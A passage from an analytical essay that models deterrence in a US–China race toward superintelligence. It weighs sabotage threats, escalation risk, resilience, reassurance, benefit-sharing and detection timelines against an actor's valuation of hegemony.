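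The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *Refining MAIM* (2025) had already argued that AI's contribution to research will grow smoothly, so a racer could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. This weakens the comparison with attacks on infrastructure. Unlike a country that shuts down an American power grid, one that automates its research a little more each month may not know when it has gone too far.

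MIRI also finds a circularity in the proposal. A state is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but without inspections it may not know when to carry out the threat. To get around this, the state might have to threaten other targets, which would be more dangerous.

### How much could sabotage stop?

Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can restore one from before an attack. Damaging the hardware is also hard. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the simulated crises the essay's author has seen, sabotage slowed AI development but never stopped it. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear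 weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that advanced AI needs data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. The supply chains for the best chips are also fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years. These are good reasons to expect long delays, but m represents a permanent return to shared survival, not a delay of a year or two.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States backs down. The chance of all three is about 25%. Even if we generously treat that as m, the required h rises only from 2 to 2.13 when k = 0.2 and the extinction risk is 50%.

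### Could sabotage start a war?

A threat of sabotage may also fail because the racer can threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that in 2018 the United States declared it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might prefer some risk of American domination to a risk of nuclear war.

Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's laboratories and might start a war over an ambiguous sign. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, missile strikes would be the only option left.

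Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race itself, because frightened states might attack whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. Dropping the proposal indeed wouldn't remove the temptation to attack, but that doesn't show that preparing for attacks makes them less likely. Nobody has tested whether states could keep to a sequence of limited steps in such a crisis. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over work that looks harmless, though they think one might take the risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very rapidly.

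### Making dominance harder to achieve

RAND researchers have proposed making countries harder to dominate instead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr favours a similar strategy, along with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country could take control of the world.

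This kind of defence raises l, because a country that loses the race can still protect itself. It also lowers h, because winning is less likely to bring lasting dominance.

However, resilience conflicts with MAIM, which works only if AI systems remain easy to sabotage. Mazarr wants states to hide, disperse and protect their systems. If Mazarr is wrong about gradual progress, the same protection could shield a bid for hegemony.

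A leading country could also try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States might show that it would not threaten its adversaries' existence even if its AI gave it the power to. In the model, reassurance raises the l a rival expects, which makes the rival less likely to race or strike. But Delaney doubts that a promise made before gaining dominance would still bind afterwards, when other countries could no longer enforce it. He suggests programming the AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but an actor that wants hegemony has no reason to accept such a limit.

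### Changing the other numbers

Convincing evidence of danger raises an actor's estimate of p. An actor with h = 1.5 has a critical risk of 33%, so raising its estimate from 20% to 40% is enough to deter it. An actor with h = 4 would still go ahead.

Better safety research can encourage an attempt by lowering p. The actor with h = 1.5 would hold back at a 40% risk but go ahead at 30%, so lowering the risk to 30% would expose humanity to that risk instead of none. The actor with h = 4 would go ahead in either case, so the same research would reduce the risk by ten percentage points. The joint safety research that Rendall and colleagues recommend is probably still worthwhile, because the actors most likely to race already accept a high risk.

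Sharing the benefits of AI makes holding back more attractive. MIRI suggests combining offers to share with threats. If sharing raises the value of shared survival from 1 to 1.5 on the original scale, an actor with h = 2 has a payoff ratio of 2/1.5 = 1.33, and its critical risk falls from 50% to 25%. Sharing works for an actor that wants wealth or medicine, but not for one that wants to rule other people.

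A better agreement can also make the shared world safer. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit AI training and dangerous research while keeping today's safe AI applications available. If such an agreement cut the background extinction risk from 20% to 5%, holding back would be worth 0.95 instead of 0.8. For an attempt with a 50% risk of extinction, the h needed to justify the gamble would rise from 1.6 to 1.9.

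Fast detection of cheating lowers q, the cheater's chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie's agreement was stable as long as a cheater's odds of winning stayed below about three to one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines how much time the other side would have to respond. If a secret project needs twelve months to gain a decisive lead, and its rival needs four months to detect it and catch up, the rival can respond in time. If more computing power cuts the twelve months to three, the same inspections no longer give the rival enough time.

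The table compares three of these measures. The detection row assumes that cheating leads to an even race and that defeat is as bad as extinction.

| Measure | Critical risk if h = 2 | Critical risk if h = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 99% |
| Sharing raises the value of restraint to 1.5 | 25% | 98.5% |
| Fast detection gives q = 0.5 | Refuses any risk | 98% |
| Sabotage with m = 0.9 and k = 0.2 | Refuses any risk | 97.2% |

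### When the prize has no limit

All these measures can deter an actor with h = 2, but they barely affect one with h = 100. If h has no limit, the actor won't be deterred by any fixed amount of sharing, a better agreement, or any evidence of danger short of proof that extinction is certain. Detection then works only if it leaves the cheater no chance of winning, and the threat of sabotage works only if the sabotage is certain to succeed.

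Harsher punishment doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the worst available punishment is as bad for the actor as extinction, so k = 1. If the risk of extinction is 50%, sabotage must stop at least 98% of attempts to deter an actor with h = 100, and at least 99.98% to deter one with h = 10,000. Such an actor may be rational and take every penalty into account, but no available penalty is large enough to deter it.

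An actor with an unbounded utility function isn't necessarily this hard to deter. It might believe hegemony is worth only 3, even though it could imagine prizes worth far more. Ordinary threats and offers would then still work.

If an actor sees an almost limitless prize, other countries can only try to make the attempt impossible. Sabotage with m = 0.9 prevents nine out of ten attempts, whatever the actor's h, but over ten attempts the actor has a 65% chance of evading it at least once. MIRI therefore recommends acting much earlier, by controlling the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rendall and colleagues warn that in the long run, better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and controls on advanced chips would then no longer prevent an attempt.
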